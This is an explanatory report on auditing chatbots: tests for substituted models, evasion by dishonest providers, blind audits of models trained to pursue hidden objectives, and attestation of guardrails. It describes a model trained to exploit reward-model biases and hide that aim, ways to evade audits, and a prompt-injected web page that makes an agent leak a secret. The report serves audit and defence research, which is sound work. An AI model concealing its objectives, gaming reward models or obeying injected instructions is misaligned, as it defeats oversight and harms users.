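Finally, the auditor counts the answers that still score above 3. If the scores followed a bell curve exactly, 200 honest answers would include an average of about 0.3 such answers. Real settings produce more, so TokenRhythm ran each claimed model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations and simulated 2,000 honest audits of each. It then set a limit on the count high enough that no configuration would exceed it in more than 5% of honest audits. With 200 requests, the limit was between five and eight answers.

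The choice of configurations strongly affects the results. The Qwen developer's own endpoint apparently penalizes repeated words. When TokenRhythm left such penalties out of its configurations, 26.9% of audits with short answers flagged that endpoint, so an auditor could have wrongly accused the developer of selling a fake version of its own model.

### Testing the 26 endpoints

TokenRhythm tested the method on 26 OpenRouter endpoints for two open models, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and nine for Gemma-4-31B-it, chosen because they appeared to serve the model plainly. Each endpoint's stated precision, if any, was at least 8-bit. None had a documented added system prompt, and all followed the temperature setting in a short test. One set of queries used a fixed temperature and limited answers to 30 tokens. The other used the provider's default settings and allowed answers of up to 400 tokens.

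The researchers also collected answers from six substitute models. To imitate a dishonest provider, they mixed these with answers they had generated themselves from the claimed model. The main collection contained 143,955 responses.

No honest endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 0.069. The test's power varied more. These are the figures for 200 requests when the substitute wrote 10% of the answers:

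| Model sold | Substitute | Short answers | Default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
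| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. The three failures all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the model on sale. With default settings, the test detected this model 69% of the time when an outside company hosted it and never when its developer did. Even when the developer's version produced a quarter of the answers, power was only 0.07. A provider would probably save little by substituting a model of the same size, but it might neglect to upgrade, and this test could easily miss that.

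The 200 requests in an audit cost less than $0.16 in total, and the audit also took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. But the auditor needs the claimed model's parameters, so the method can't check a reseller of GPT-5 or Claude.

The 26 endpoints are classed as honest based on what their providers said and on the short temperature test. If one of them had been replacing a few answers, failing to flag it would have counted as a success. The substitution results also come from artificial mixtures, not from a provider caught cheating. Both sets of results cover only two models, so an auditor would need to repeat the calibration for any other model.

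TokenRhythm adapted the rank test and Model Equality Testing to allow for the same range of honest configurations. With 200 requests and short answers, neither had any power against the paper's main examples of 10% substitution. Both tests react to changes that affect every answer, so a limit high enough to allow for an unusual temperature also lets a few substituted answers pass. This comparison shows how much the older tests depend on their designers' assumption that the auditor would know the right settings. They could still be useful where that assumption holds.

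### How many requests are enough?

If a provider replaces a share ρ of its answers at random, the chance that N requests include no substituted answer at all is

(1 − ρ)^N

If a provider replaces 10% of answers, a test of 20 requests has about a 12% chance of including no replaced answers (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). With 200 requests, that chance is less than one in a billion. Even if the provider replaces only 1% of answers, 200 requests have about an 87% chance of including at least one replaced answer.

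These figures make auditing look easier than it is, because an auditor can receive a substituted answer without recognising it. For example, two models may both answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. In an audit of 200 requests with 10% substitution, about 20 answers come from the substitute, but only some of them will score above 3.

For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, API-TAIL's limit was seven, so the auditor needed at least eight high scores to flag the endpoint. If half of the substitute's answers scored above 3 and no honest ones did, the auditor would expect ten high scores and would flag the endpoint about 79% of the time. If only 30% of the substitute's answers scored above 3, that rate would fall to 25%, and if 10% did, to about 0.1%. In all three cases, the auditor would almost certainly have received some substituted answers.

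More requests help, but they also add honest answers, some of which score above 3 by chance. An audit of 400 requests with 5% substitution contains about 20 substituted answers, as does an audit of 200 requests with 10% substitution. But the test had less power against the outside host's Qwen3.6-27B in the larger audit, at 0.17 instead of 0.33 for short answers and 0.30 instead of 0.69 with default settings, probably because the limit has to rise with the number of honest answers.

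Zhang and colleagues designed IRIS to estimate, before an audit begins, how many requests it will need. They calculate that each halving of the substituted share roughly doubles that number, as long as enough of the substitute's answers stand out. The drop in API-TAIL's power suggests that doubling the requests isn't always enough.

IRIS can also estimate how many answers the provider replaced. If a is the share of honest answers that stand out, q the share of the substitute's answers that do, and f the share in the audit, then the estimated substitution rate is

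(f − a) / (q − a)

For example, if 2% of honest answers and 42% of the substitute's answers stand out, and the auditor finds 6%, the estimate is 0.04/0.40, or 10%. This calculation requires knowing which substitute the provider used. An auditor who doesn't know can set q to 1, its highest possible value, and get a minimum of about 4%.

In tests on commercial models, IRIS detected 30% substitution with an average power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.017. The tests included only pairs of models that IRIS had already been able to tell apart, so the power would probably be lower for an arbitrary pair.

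### Providers that try to avoid detection

Cai and colleagues studied four ways in which a provider might hide a substitution. The simplest is using a quantized version of the advertised model, which gives very similar answers. They trained programs to distinguish four models' answers from those of their 8-bit versions, and the programs were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Scores on standard exams were also usually too close to reveal the difference.

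A provider can also mix real and substituted answers at random. Cai and his co-authors found that Model Equality Testing could detect quantization in some large models when the quantized version produced every answer. When it produced only 20% of the answers, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate.

The other two evasions are recognising well-known test questions, as a reseller could do with LLMmap's, and withholding information that an auditor could use. Token probabilities reveal much more than text does, but four of the 11 providers that the researchers listed in March 2025 didn't return any. Even leaving the temperature undisclosed helps a provider, because it could blame a low exam score on that setting.

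The newer tests address some of these problems. The rank test uses ordinary questions, and API-TAIL looks for occasional substitutes and needs only text from the endpoint. But TokenRhythm's experiments assumed that every request had the same chance of going to the substitute. A provider could send the substitute only the easiest requests, where the two models would give nearly the same answer, and leave far less evidence. Customers would also lose less, though they would still be paying for a model they didn't get.

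The rank test's evaluation didn't include a provider that knew the full method. Cai and colleagues concluded that no existing software test was reliable against a determined provider, so they favored running models in trusted execution environments.

### When the difference is a system prompt

On a wrapper like the airline's bot, the deployer's own system prompt can also cause a positive result on these tests, even if the model is the right one.

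The rank test doesn't distinguish a hidden prompt from a different model. It tests whether the endpoint behaves identically to the reference copy, so either one counts as a violation. This is reasonable for a company that sells direct access to a model and shouldn't add instructions, but a wrapper is supposed to have them.

TokenRhythm included one default system prompt among its honest configurations but excluded endpoints with their own documented prompts from the 26 and reported them separately. One of these endpoints sold Qwen3.8-27B with a prompt its provider openly added, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with default settings. The maximum false-alarm rate of 0.069 therefore doesn't apply to a chatbot like the airline's.

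Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't by itself distinguish a substituted model from added documents, tools or other changes to the service.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, measured how often this confusion occurs. They took five small open models and added a system prompt without changing anything else. The prompt was either a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Since the model was always the right one, every flag was a false alarm:

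| Test | Single space | Short sentence | Customer-service prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 10 of 15 |
| Rank test | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 8 of 15 |
| Adapted version of LLMmap | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 15 |
| AgentProv | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 15 |

The customer-service prompt is the closest to the airline's, and it made the rank test flag all five models. Five models are too few to estimate error rates precisely, but the result is bad enough to rule out using the rank test on a wrapper without knowing its prompt.

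AgentProv avoids most of these false alarms by comparing which tools a model chooses, not how it words its answers. The auditor gives the model a simple task, such as sending a greeting by email, and offers several tools that would do it equally well, such as one for Gmail and one for Outlook. Models tend to favor particular tools, and a prompt about tone or customer service is unlikely to change which ones. The auditor runs each of 20 such tasks 50 times and compares the choices with those of a reference copy. The method told the two models apart in all 630 possible pairs of 36 open models.

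Wang and his co-authors also tried to defeat the test by instructing one OpenAI model to imitate another. The test still detected the substitute, even when the prompt included examples of the other model's choices. This suggests that a system prompt can't easily make one model pass for another in a test of this kind.

The method raised false alarms for two of six models when a prompt gave detailed rules for using tools, and the airline's bot may well have such rules for looking up bookings. The auditor also has to be able to offer the model new tools, so the airline or its plugin company could use the method, but not a passenger with only a chat window.

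Wang and colleagues also looked for hidden prompts by comparing the token counts that providers reported with the counts that each model's official format should produce. Of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, 44% deviated from the official format on ordinary prompts. Nine had a constant surplus, which the researchers interpret as hidden prompts. But five of the nine surpluses were a single token, which could just as easily be a small difference in formatting. The largest was 25 tokens, enough for a short instruction.

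If the airline shared its system prompt, refund policy and tools in confidence, the auditor could set up the reference copy the same way. Without the prompt, the auditor could add many plausible customer-service prompts to API-TAIL's honest configurations. That should reduce false alarms, but it would probably also raise the limit and let more substitutes through. The airline's real prompt might also be unlike any the auditor added.

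## A planted objective: what auditors needed in order to find it

Lineage tests can show which model a chatbot was fine-tuned from, but not what the extra training taught it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find this out. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it without telling them what the objective was.

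### How the model learned its aim

Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a second program that scores answers in place of human judges. Reward models make mistakes that a chatbot can learn to exploit. The planted objective was to do this systematically, by giving whatever answers a reward model would score highly, whether or not they helped the user.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on an openly available Llama model. They followed the same three stages as the original, with some changes of method:

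1. The model trained on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. One claimed that recipes score higher if they include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong.
2. Further training reinforced answers that acted on these biases, except for a few that the researchers held back.
3. The model then learned to resist questions about its aim.

Hiding the planted objective was consistent with pursuing it, because one of the invented biases was that reward models heavily penalise answers admitting that training flaws might affect a chatbot's behaviour.

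The replica also acted on the five biases the researchers had held back, which had appeared only in the documents. This suggests it had learned something more general than a list of specific behaviors.

### What the four teams found

Three teams could examine the original model's weights and training data. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, much as a paying customer could. Only the first three teams found the planted objective.

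The successful teams' methods included unusual prompts, searches of the training data and *sparse autoencoders*, which are separate programs that break a model's internal activity into recurring patterns, some of which correspond to recognisable topics. These methods work well together. An auditor who notices chocolate in a savoury recipe can search the training data for "chocolate" and find a document that explains it. If a pattern is active when the model shows several odd habits, the auditor can look for training documents that also activate it.

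Sheshadri and colleagues found such a pattern in their replica. It was active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or quoted a country's population, and when it read the documents describing those biases. But it was also active on chemistry and technology in general, and the researchers don't know whether it would have led an auditor to the planted objective. The original audit had an advantage here because its autoencoder had been trained on the invented documents.

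An experiment with four teams and one model can show that such an audit is possible, but not how much each kind of access helps. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show which of the two they needed.

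The aim may still have been detectable from outside, even though the fourth team failed to find it. Marks and colleagues later had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases. At that rate, 100 samples have about a 70% chance of containing at least one clue. Having the model continue a text about "the assistant" worked in 11.4% of samples. Both techniques almost never worked on the replica, which had stronger training against disclosure. They also require control over how the model's input is formatted, which a chat window doesn't give.

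### Automating the audit

Human auditors can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an attempt to avoid this problem with an AI agent that plans and runs the investigation itself. The agent could chat with the original model, search the training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. In one example, these tools suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by asking the model questions.

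A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of runs. It often fixed on an early idea and stopped looking for others. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and training-data search were key to these successes. These figures may somewhat overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic had also used this audit to develop it.

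One model is still a narrow test, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from the same Llama base for *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, self-promotion, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with documents describing it or with sample conversations showing it. They then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess to the behaviour.

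An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with its best tool. With that tool, a second model wrote many openings, and the target continued them as plain text, outside the chat format.

Tools that examined the models' internals did worse than this. One meant to make models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because models falsely admitted to misconduct and sent the agent after false leads. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a much better version of that tool, which found 83–91% of the behaviours in document-trained models. Evidently, how well a team builds a tool can matter as much as the access the team has.

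AuditBench's agent had no training data to search, even when it could examine a model's internals, so its results don't necessarily contradict the original audit, where the teams with access to the weights won. Its "black-box" tools also gave it more access than a customer has. Even in ordinary chat, the agent could write the system prompt, which a visitor to a company's website can't do. The 35.5% is therefore probably too high for someone using a finished product, and the 58.0% certainly depends on more access than a chat window provides.

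The training method strongly affected how often the tools succeeded. The plain-text tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training, success averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. This matters for commercial chatbots because sample conversations are an obvious way to teach a bot to sell something.

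Most deployers may not bother with concealment training, however, so asking a bot directly is worthwhile. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this training, models trained on conversations confessed in response to about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents to about 51%. The stronger concealment training cut these rates to about 1% and 2%.

Every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a model without one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models in a blind test. A human working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and cleared both harmless models. But the saboteurs had no training in concealment, and five models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

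### What training data adds

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can see the training data, the base model and the result. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, measured how much each kind of access helped such a company. Their agent audited eight harmful fine-tunes and five benign ones, 20 times each. These are its detection rates when the threshold allowed false alarms in at most 1% or 5% of audits of benign models:

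| What the agent could use | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the base model and the fine-tune | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Questions and training data | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Questions, training data, data summaries, tailored tests and a code tool | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Asking questions alone failed because many of the fine-tunes behaved normally until someone asked in the right way. One answered dangerous requests only if the user wrote them in a cipher. The agent learned the cipher from the training examples, sent the fine-tune a coded question about making a bomb, and decoded the reply.

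The results in the 1% column are fragile because each set of tools had only 100 audits of benign models, so a 1% limit allows a single false alarm. Removing the code tool from the full set cut detection from 56.2% to 4.2% in that column, but only from 60.1% to 59.5% in the other column. The large advantage over questions alone appears in both. Egler and colleagues also had another agent review ten separate audits that used questions and training data. This review detected 49.4% of harmful fine-tunes with no false alarms.

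These results support the view that training data was a main reason the original teams succeeded, since auditors can use it to work out what to ask. The results are not conclusive, because the fine-tunes were designed to get round safety rules, not to pursue a hidden aim.

### Comparing a fine-tune with its base

Without training data, an auditor can look for traces of it in the differences between the fine-tune and its base. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, give both models the same ordinary web text and compare their *logits*, the raw scores from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next token. For a token v after a text x, the difference is

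Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the fine-tune − logit of v in the base

A model trained on cake recipes may give "cake" a slightly higher score even in a text about something else, although it would almost never write the word there. The method records the 100 tokens whose scores increase most at each position in a text, then counts which tokens appear on these lists most often. The researchers suggest using the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 lists.

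On the replica of the hidden-aim model, the method found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. "Chocolate" ranked eighth, and several versions of "AI" were near the top. This is impressive for a method that doesn't involve questioning the model about its behaviour, but Kocher and colleagues already had the list of biases to match the tokens against. Without that list, an auditor who saw "chocolate" would know to investigate the topic but wouldn't know what the model did with it.

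The method in *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) also needs only the two models' logits. It amplifies the differences between them as the fine-tuned model generates text, and it recovered planted facts word for word, including names and numbers. Other comparison methods work less well on models trained on conversations. The method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, which isolates the dominant direction of change in the weights, found many more of the behaviours in AuditBench's document-trained models than earlier methods did, but was little better than the baseline on conversation-trained ones.

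In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) create hundreds of fine-tuned models with known behaviours and train a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that causes those models to report their behaviours. An auditor can then attach the adapter to any other fine-tune of the same base model to try to make it describe its own training. An agent with the adapter succeeded on 59% of AuditBench audits, against 53% for the next-best tool in that comparison. AuditBench's newer figure for its best tool is 58.0%, so the adapter's advantage may be small.

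With the adapter, the replica reported 16 of its 52 biases, compared with two without it. It never reported its planted objective, which was to please reward models. Shenoy and colleagues also warn that the adapter produces many false positives, because it tends to report behaviours from its own training that the audited model doesn't have. Its reports are therefore best treated as hypotheses to test.

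An auditor with a specific suspicion can test it by training the model a little further. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour but let only a small share of the trainable parameters change. This is often enough to bring out a tendency the model already has, but not to create a new one. They measure

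R = behaviour score after limited training / behaviour score after full training

An R near 1 means that limited training was nearly as effective as full training. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When training could change 5% of the trainable parameters, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which earlier searches had not found in the model.

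The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from their base model, using examples related to, but not the same as, the hidden behaviours. The researchers had chosen models that displayed their behaviours clearly, and they haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. To use the method, an auditor must also guess the behaviour and be able to train the model.

### A shopping bot that favours one brand

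Suppose an online shop fine-tunes its bot on sample conversations that steer customers towards one brand of headphones. None of these studies tested such a bot, but they suggest what different people could detect.

A customer might notice that the bot keeps recommending the same brand. That alone is weak evidence of a planted objective, because ordinary models strongly favour familiar brands without being trained to. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) offered three models one real brand and nine invented ones, with identical product details. The models chose the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

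A better test is to swap the brand names and leave the descriptions unchanged, as *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) does to measure brand bias. The customer could paste in descriptions of two pairs of headphones, ask which to buy, and repeat the question in a new chat with the names swapped. If the recommendation follows the name, the bot favours the brand. To see whether this goes beyond the usual preference for famous names, the customer would need to run the same test on the base model. If, say, the bot chose the brand in 90 of 100 trials and the base model did so in 60, the shop's configuration would probably account for the extra 30. The customer still couldn't tell whether the cause was training or a system prompt.

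Customers can sometimes protect themselves from a chatbot's bias without knowing its cause. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), first asking for a neutral comparison table cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% on average across ten open models. The bias there came from a system prompt. The remedy may work less well on a fine-tuned bot, because training might also affect what the bot puts in the table.

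A bias that appears only in certain conversations would be much harder to find. The shop's bot might push the brand only when someone is buying a gift and hasn't mentioned a budget. AuditBench includes a similar case, a model that gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this through ordinary chat. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this technique, the agent found the behaviour in at least 14 of 16 runs on the versions with weaker concealment training. Customers couldn't use it through the shop's chat window.

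If the shop used the platform's fine-tuning service, the platform is in the best position to find a planted objective. It could count how often each brand appears in the training conversations, look for the circumstances in which the bot recommends each one, and compare the fine-tuned model with the base model in those circumstances. But it would have to look for commercial bias, whereas Egler and colleagues had their agent look for danger. It might also decide that a shop is entitled to promote a brand, in which case the problem would be the lack of disclosure.

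Training data can also look harmless even when it produces a harmful model. In that study, the harmful fine-tune that the agent detected least often had been trained on lists of numbers written by another misaligned model. If the shop trained an open model on its own computers, a company that only hosted the finished bot would have no training data to inspect.

An auditor with the weights could compare the bot with its base model, without the shop's system prompt, to check that the bias came from training. Diff Mining might reveal a brand the auditor hadn't suspected, since the brand's name could be among the tokens with higher scores. The auditor could then give both models the limited training that Kane and colleagues describe, once with examples promoting the suspected brand and once with examples promoting a rival. If the bot learned to promote the suspected brand much more readily than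 the base model did, but showed no such advantage with the rival, that would support the finding.

Even then, the auditor might not know whether the shop intended the bias. If the training conversations were real sales chats and the brand had sold well, the bot could have learned to favour it by accident. To tell the difference, the auditor would need the training data and the shop's records of how it chose or wrote the conversations.

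## Proof-of-Guardrail: proving which software handled a reply

An auditor who examines the shop's fine-tune in confidence still has to trust the shop that customers are talking to the same model. Testing the live bot isn't enough to confirm this, because a dishonest provider may recognise the tests. This is one reason Cai and colleagues favoured trusted execution environments. In *remote attestation*, another computer obtains and checks such an environment's signed record of the software it loaded.

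Many developers claim that a safety filter, or guardrail, checks their chatbot's replies, but users can't tell whether the filter is running. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses remote attestation to let developers prove the filter is running without revealing the chatbot's system prompt.

### How remote attestation works

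The developer publishes the source code of a program that contains the filter and passes messages between the user and the chatbot. The proof then takes five steps:

1. The program starts inside the protected area, which Amazon calls an *enclave*. The hardware computes a hash of the program as it loads. This hash is the *measurement*, m.
2. The program loads the developer's chatbot, including the system prompt. The hardware has already recorded m, so nothing in the chatbot affects it.
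3. The user sends a message, x. The program runs the chatbot, applies the filter and produces a reply, r.
4. The program computes a second hash, d = Hash(x, r), and requests an attestation. The hardware puts m and d in one document and signs it with a key that the developer cannot reach.
5. The user receives the reply and the document, then checks the signature, m and d.

To check the signature, the user follows a chain of certificates, which are signed statements that a key is genuine. The chain leads from the key that signed the document to a root key that the company behind the hardware publishes (Amazon for its enclaves, Intel for its protected environments). The user then compares m with a measurement computed from the published source code, and d with a hash of the message and reply.

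The hardware signs whatever value of d the program supplies without checking it, so a program that skips the filter could still get a signature for its reply. The user can trust d only because m identifies a program whose public code applies the filter before it computes the hash, so someone has to read that code.

### One exchange, checked

The researchers tried the system on the messaging app Telegram with a bot built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and answer messages for its owner. In their example, a user asks whether to put an entire $20,000 savings account into a newly launched crypto token, and tells the bot to attest its answer. The bot advises against it and suggests risking a few percent at most.

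Below the advice, the bot gives a measurement that begins 5760ec66 and a hash of its reply that begins 27d0dff5. It also prints "tee_verified: true", which isn't evidence because any chatbot can write those words. The evidence is in the signed document, which the user requests with a special command. The filter program attaches this document, so the language model can't invent or garble it.

The user hashes the exact text of the reply and gets the code that begins 27d0dff5, so nobody has altered the reply. Amazon's signature is valid. The user also builds the published program and gets the expected measurement, which begins 5760ec66.

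Suppose the developer takes money from the token's issuer and changes one line of the program so that it skips the filter whenever a message mentions the token. When the edited program starts, the hardware records a different m. The signature is still valid because the hardware signed the document, and d still matches because the program still hashes its reply correctly. Only the comparison of m with the published code fails. If the developer writes the old m into the document to hide the change, the signature check fails instead.

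Jin and colleagues simulated this kind of change and two others:

| What they changed | Check that failed | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| One line of the filter's code | Measurement | 10 of 10 |
| One byte of the signed document | Signature | 100 of 100 |
| The reply shown to the user | Hash of the exchange | 100 of 100 |

These results confirm that the checks work as designed, but any correct implementation should catch such easy attacks. None of the three simulations included an attempt to fool the filter or to bypass it from inside the enclave.

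The Telegram version also leaves the user's message out of d and hashes only the reply, so the document doesn't show which question the bot was answering. This hardly matters for the savings advice, which names the token and the sum. But a developer could present an attested "Yes, that is safe" as the answer to many different questions. Hashing the message too, as in step 4, prevents this.

### What the measurement leaves out

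Jin and colleagues deliberately left the chatbot out of the measurement because developers regard their system prompts as trade secrets. An honest financial adviser and a bot instructed to promote the token would therefore have the same measurement m, and both could produce valid proofs.

The airline could use this system for its help bot. A passenger who asked about the cancelled flight would learn that a particular filter had checked the reply. But a filter that looks for dangerous or abusive content isn't designed to block advice to take the voucher.

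The airline could instead publish a filter meant to block any reply that recommends a voucher over a larger refund. The proof would then be useful to the passenger, because the filter would apply whatever the secret prompt contained. Its usefulness would still depend on how reliably the filter detected such advice.

The proof also provides little information about the model. In the experiments, the replies came from GPT-5.1 through an outside API. The published code lists the outside services that the program may call, and the program can check that it has reached the genuine server. A user can therefore find out where the requests went, but not which model answered them.

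This also affects the filter. For content safety, the researchers used Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and called it through OpenRouter. The hardware measured the code that sent messages to Llama Guard and acted on its verdicts, but not Llama Guard itself. If the company hosting it had substituted a weaker model, m would have stayed the same. Jin and colleagues let users decide whether to trust such services. A user who doesn't would need one of the statistical tests for substituted models, or a filter that runs entirely inside the enclave.

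### Delay, cost and the researchers' warnings

The researchers compared the system with the same software running outside an enclave:

| Task | Outside an enclave | Inside | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply, content-safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Reply, fact-checking test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |

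Producing an attestation added about 0.1 seconds, and checking it took about 0.005 seconds. Individual times varied a lot, so the percentages are rough. The extra time came from encryption and from passing network traffic in and out of the enclave. A user would notice this delay much less than the wait for the fact-checker, Loki, which searches the web for evidence about each claim and took 16 seconds even without the enclave.

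The enclave required a computer that cost $0.192 an hour. Without the enclave, the bot could have run on a smaller one that cost $0.0104 an hour. Monthly, that is about $140 instead of $8, excluding the cost of any models. A business could easily afford this, but a hobbyist with a free Telegram bot might not bother.

Jin and colleagues insist that nobody should present this kind of proof as proof of safety. A valid proof shows that the filter ran, but the filter can still be wrong. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were actually safe. Loki caught 81% of false claims but also rejected 39% of true ones.

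Because the filter's code is public, a dishonest developer can make it perform even worse by running a private copy and rewording bad advice until it passes. The researchers give the example of a financial news bot that misleads users this way while presenting genuine proofs.

The agent might also bypass the filter from inside. OpenClaw can run commands, and a flaw in the measured program could let the unmeasured agent change what happens after the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text, such as prompts, not code. This would make the proof safer but exclude many useful agents.

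Finally, someone has to judge whether the filter is any good. The researchers expect most users to rely on a wider community to test filters and publish the results. Proof that a reply went through a filter nobody respects would add little to the developer's promise.

### Trusting the maker of the hardware

Anyone who accepts an attestation trusts the company whose root key is at the end of the certificate chain. In Jin and colleagues' system, that company is Amazon, which also rents out the computer. They argue that the developer already depends on the cloud company, so the system doesn't add another organisation to trust. The user may see this differently, since the developer chose Amazon.

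The hardware can also leak secrets. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which someone with physical access installs a device in the computer and extracts protected data. SC Media reported that TEE.fail could obtain attestation keys. Anyone with such a key can sign false statements that pass the signature check.

Intel (2025) responded that its technology was not meant to resist physical attacks of this type, and SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. *TEE Anchor* explains that a fix would require changes to the processor itself, and that computers in guarded data centres are harder to attack this way because the attacker has to install the device.

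The computer's location therefore matters a great deal when the deployer is the suspect. If the airline runs its bot in its own offices, it has all the physical access it needs. If it rents space in a large data centre, it would need help from someone inside. An auditor should find out who can open the machine before relying on the signature.

Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting a root secret from one older generation of AMD server processors using software alone. Other attacks use *side channels*, such as timing or patterns of memory use, to infer secrets. Designers often exclude these attacks from their guarantees. For example, the system in Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues' *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) does not cover timing attacks.

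Attestation is still useful despite these weaknesses, because forging an attestation takes much more skill than editing a system prompt or making a false claim on a help page. But its reliability depends on the hardware's current security, so it also helps to check whether the maker has reported problems with that processor.

### Getting from source code to a measurement

The comparison with published code works only if the user can reproduce m. This is hard because building the same source code twice doesn't always give the same program. The build may insert the date or use a newer version of a software library. Either would change m, and an honest developer would then fail the check.

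The solution is a *reproducible build*, a build process that always produces an identical program from the same source. The developer has to fix the version of every component and remove anything that varies between builds, such as dates. In Jin and colleagues' system, this applies to a small operating system, several libraries and a startup script as well as the filter, because the measured package includes them all.

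Every update also changes m, even one that only fixes a typo. Someone then has to review the new code and publish the new expected value, or users will see an alarm. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team working on this kind of infrastructure, lists software updates among its problems.

A correct m also doesn't show what the software does after it starts. Shiina and colleagues point out that a protected machine can still send data over the network or write it to a disk, so users have to know that the code behaves well. They expect users to read the code or rely on an auditor who has.

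In one demonstration, a user tells an agent a secret and later asks for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contains a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent sends it, but its answer mentions only the opening hours. Attestation wouldn't reveal anything wrong, because the right software was running throughout.

Their own system, CORDE, deals with this by recording every transfer before it happens. The user can later read what left the protected area, who received it and the stated reason. Recording the transfers added about 0.5% to the time agents took on a standard set of tasks. Such a record would have helped users of custom GPTs, who could not see what data an Action had sent, though they still wouldn't have known what the recipient did with it.

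### Graphics processors

Jin and colleagues ran their enclave on an ordinary processor, which was enough because the models ran elsewhere. A deployer that wants to attest a large model must also cover the graphics processors, which are separate devices with their own memory. If the attestation covers only the main processor, the protected program may be sending its data to an unprotected device.

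Newer graphics processors, such as Nvidia's H100, also have a protected mode. Shiina and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which protected software on the main processor verifies the graphics processor and then treats it as part of the same protected area. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) combined an Intel processor with an H100 this way to build a test environment for regulators. The attestations added less than 1% to running times. Several regulators can check the same signed report without trusting each other, but they all have to trust Intel and Nvidia.

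This requirement limits which services can use attestation. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation depends on particular graphics processors and does not work on TPUs or Trainium, the AI chips that Google and Amazon design. A company that serves its models on those chips would have to move them to other hardware to use attestation.

### Confidential AI services in 2026

Companies mostly use this technology for privacy. In *confidential AI*, the model runs in a protected area so that the company operating the service can't read what customers type. The same attestation can also be used to reveal a chatbot's configuration.

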